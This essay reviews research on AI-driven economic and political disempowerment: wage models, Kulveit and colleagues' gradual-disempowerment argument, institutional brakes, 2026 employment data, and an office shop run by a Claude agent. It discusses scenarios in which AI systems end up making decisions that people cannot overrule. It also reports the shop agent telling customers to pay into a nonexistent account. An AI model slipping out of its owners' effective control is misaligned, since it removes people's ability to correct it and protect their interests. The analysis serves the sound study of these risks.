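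Whether wages can keep rising depends largely on whether human tasks have a maximum complexity. Korinek and Suh point out that the brain's computing power is finite, which suggests that there is a maximum. Without one, wages could rise forever, provided enough hard tasks remained and capital grew fast enough. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek likewise stresses how complex the work is and how fast AI improves.

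Scarce natural resources worsen the outlook for wages. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that receives 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. Society could keep wages up by reserving some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, or by slowing automation, but slowing it would mean giving up a growing share of output.

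Physical work might take longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) extends Restrepo's model to include physical tasks that are much harder to automate. In the extended model, labour's share of income can stay above zero. That outcome doesn't fit the scenario, in which machines run the power stations and factories themselves.

### Gradual disempowerment

These models assume that courts enforce property rights and governments go on governing while people's work loses its value. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that these institutions serve people partly because they need them. Their argument has six steps:

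1. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because none of these systems can run without human work and thought.
3. As AI takes over that work and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
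5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can spread. A company can use its profits to change the law, for instance, and then use the law to increase its profits.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence events, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

No AI system has to rebel, and each one may do exactly what its owner asks.

Workers receive about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumers do about 70 per cent of the spending. Companies make what people want because people have wages to spend. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would make what its new recipients wanted.

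Governments need people to pay taxes and enforce orders. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, but wouldn't have that worry with automated weapons. AI could also help the police stop a protest before it began. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states gave people schools and votes partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers.

Culture depends on people believing and repeating ideas. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, spread and consumed most of what there is to read and watch, harmful ideas could thrive without human followers.

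People might notice all this and still fail to stop it. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that didn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Some remedies also shift the problem from one part of society to another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could buy what they needed, but they would rely for that income on a government that no longer needed them.

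Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous while AI systems make most of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs in a booming economy, because machines outbid them for land and energy or because companies stop making what people need.

### Oil states, pensioners and resistance

The closest existing comparison is with rentier states, which are funded by oil money rather than taxes. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments listen less to their citizens when they need them less. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, naming Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and says most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. It proposes taxing AI use before governments lose the incentive to do so.

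Oil money doesn't always make a government neglect or silence its people. Citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman have little political power, but they get free health care and, in many cases, comfortable government jobs. Their position is closer to relative disempowerment, and to a pleasant captivity, than to destitution. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. But these governments still need human soldiers and police and have reason to fear a revolt. AI could remove those reasons to keep people comfortable.

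Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most do no paid work, yet governments in rich countries protect their pensions carefully. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and many workers expect to draw a pension themselves and have parents who already depend on one. This suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while elections decide who governs and most voters support the arrangement.

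In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that in Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes things worse and society slides towards disaster without serious resistance. Jedlička argues that people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. In the same way, fear of losing control to AI could start a mass movement long before anyone lost it. Jedlička calls this kind of upheaval a "social singularity".

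The objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A frightened population might elect a government that restricted AI, but a frightened government might instead automate its police sooner. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would gradually weaken resistance. Their argument is strongest where rivals can't agree to slow down, and weaker where one law binds them all.

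*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) tries to define permanent disempowerment formally. It rates people's influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence and never again have a realistic way to regain it. People could meet this definition while remaining numerous and prosperous, as the residents of a pleasant simulation might. There is no agreed way to measure influence on this scale, so it clarifies what people disagree about but doesn't show how close we are to disempowerment.

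### Influence lost in conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a small-scale version of the problem in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They asked whether each conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, because someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still get where they want to go.

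The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked Claude to write whole exchanges with romantic partners, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying. A few later regretted sending the messages and made comments such as "it wasn't me". Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more highly than average.

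Those ratings help explain how people could hand over decisions without anyone forcing them to. The study is much weaker evidence for gradual disempowerment as a whole, because in most cases Sharma and colleagues could see only what a conversation might lead to, and they studied individuals rather than governments or markets. Moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but that finding comes from conversations that users chose to give feedback on, and the mix of those users may have changed. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the study's four authors, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

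### Institutions as a brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think how fast people and organisations change will determine the pace of that transformation. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle.

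One example is medicine. AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could speed up trials, perhaps by testing some drugs on computers, so that patients benefit sooner.

They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because the result is specific to the agents tested and could soon be out of date.

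Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity. Factories could buy electric power in the 1880s, but American manufacturing's largest gains came only in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around many small motors. AI may spread faster, because a new company can organise itself around AI from the start without needing a new building.

Kapoor and colleagues see institutions as a source of stability, while Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken them. Each view fits some institutions better than others. A software company that moves slowly can lose its customers within a year, but a court or drug regulator has no competitor in its own country, so it can stay slow for as long as voters and politicians allow.

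Delaying automation wouldn't by itself change where the economy ends up, but it could change how people fare along the way. In Korinek and Suh's model, slower automation gives capital time to grow, which keeps labour scarce. A delay would also give people time to buy shares, pass laws or change course while their votes and work still counted.

### Jobs in 2026

People still do most of the world's work, and the evidence that AI is replacing them is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare jobs where AI can do much of the work with jobs where it can't. They published new results in August 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*.

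As its title says, the paper found no job losses across the whole economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations was 19 per cent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier the gap was 15 per cent. Companies seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more. There is no such gap for experienced workers, and their employment has risen in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice rather than from books.

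Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused all of this. The gap remains when they leave out technology companies and allow for higher interest rates, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the trends began before many people used generative AI, and the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used the official US household survey and found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026. They compared those months with earlier summers, because graduates' unemployment is nearly two percentage points higher in summer. They also compared recent graduates with older ones and with young people who hadn't been to college. When they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, the rate was almost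 two points higher, but it still hadn't risen significantly in 2026.

Both findings could be true. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a restaurant instead adds to the gap in exposed occupations but isn't unemployed. The results fit the early part of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, in which machines take over some tasks while labour overall remains scarce. They can't show which scenario will follow, because wages also rise at first in the baseline AGI scenario.

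### AI agents in business

In 2025 Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It found suppliers, set prices and answered customers. It also sold metal cubes at a loss, let people talk it into discounts, and told some customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. Later that year, newer models with better tools made a profit in most weeks, though employees could still talk them into bad deals.

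Those models are now well out of date, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The test is more useful for showing what running a business involves. People stocked the shelves, and Anthropic could have closed the shop at any time. An agent can make every commercial decision while its owner keeps the profits and the power to replace it.

An AI would control a business in the way the scenario requires only if the owner could not overrule it, or could not tell when to. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check, which is a reason to expect the second problem. An owner who approves everything the AI recommends, because refusing has always lost money, has only formal control of the business.

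### How these pictures compare with the scenario

| | Restrepo; Korinek and Suh | Kulveit and colleagues | Kapoor and colleagues | The scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Owners and consumers, through markets | Officially people, in practice more and more AI systems | People, through institutions that they reform | AI systems |
| What people own | Their labour and whatever machines they have bought | A shrinking share of the economy | Roughly what they own now | Outside the simulation, only what the AI lets them keep |
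| What people know | The prices and wages they face | Less and less about how decisions are made | Enough to regulate AI, if institutions adapt | Possibly nothing about the outside world |
| What keeps people provided for | Wages, income from property or transfers | Savings, votes and state support, while they last | Jobs and public institutions | The AI's goals |
| How it could fail | Wages collapse and owners don't share | Necessities become too expensive for people | Institutions adapt too slowly | The AI has the wrong goals, and nobody inside can correct them |

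The largest difference is what keeps people alive. In a market economy, a shareholder who can't work can live on her dividends as long as others respect her ownership and keep paying them, even if nobody cares about her. In the scenario, people live because the AI wants them to.

This difference narrows once AI systems also run the courts and the police. A share certificate is worth something only if its owner's rights are enforced. If an AI system does the enforcing, the shareholder depends on its goals almost as much as a person in a pod does. Her property can't protect her from that system, though she may still be safer for a while because she can see what is happening and sell her shares.

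None of the economic scenarios involves hiding the real world from people. People in a disempowered society might not understand why prices rose or how a law came about, but they would know that they lived on Earth and that machines did most of the work.

### Where they could meet

Kulveit and colleagues mention one way this scenario could come about. Even in an economy where people couldn't afford basic goods, machine thinking would still cost little, so entertainment in virtual worlds full of AI characters might remain abundant. Drugs that keep people in pleasant states of mind might also remain abundant.

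Suppose a man receives $40 a day from the state. He spends $15 on rent, $10 on food and $15 on going out. Machines then bid up the price of land and energy, so his rent rises to $24 and his food to $13. He has $3 left, which is too little for a train ticket and a meal with friends but might buy a whole day in a virtual world. He would go there because he can afford little else, not because he has decided that simulated life is better. If his friends are in the same position, he will find them there too.

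This wouldn't work at today's prices, because a chip that rents for $3 an hour costs $48 for sixteen hours. The price would have to fall sixteenfold, or many users would have to share a chip. Energy also sets a limit. A chip that draws 1,000 watts uses 16 kilowatt-hours in that time, which costs $1.60 at ten cents each, and the competition that raised his rent would raise the price of electricity too.

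The man in this example isn't yet living in the scenario. That would take several further changes, and the economic models don't imply any of them:

- AI systems would have to control the state that pays him and the companies that supply him, so that no human owner or voter could overrule them.
- They would have to go on paying for his food and shelter although he produced nothing they needed.
- He would have to spend nearly all his time in a virtual world convincing enough to replace most of what he sees, hears and feels. The few hours a week that young American men were spending on games by 2015 are nowhere near that.
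- The makers of that world would have to intend it to please him.

The last of these is harder to meet than it looks. A company that charges by the hour gains from customers who can't stop, even if they aren't enjoying themselves. Kulveit and colleagues warn of entertainment that exploits human weaknesses for the benefit of AI systems. A company also has little reason to please people who have no money. The state could pay for the virtual worlds to keep people quiet, as Roman emperors paid for public games, but an automated police force might make that unnecessary. So even here, a pleasant world would need somebody, human or machine, who wanted the people in it to be happy.
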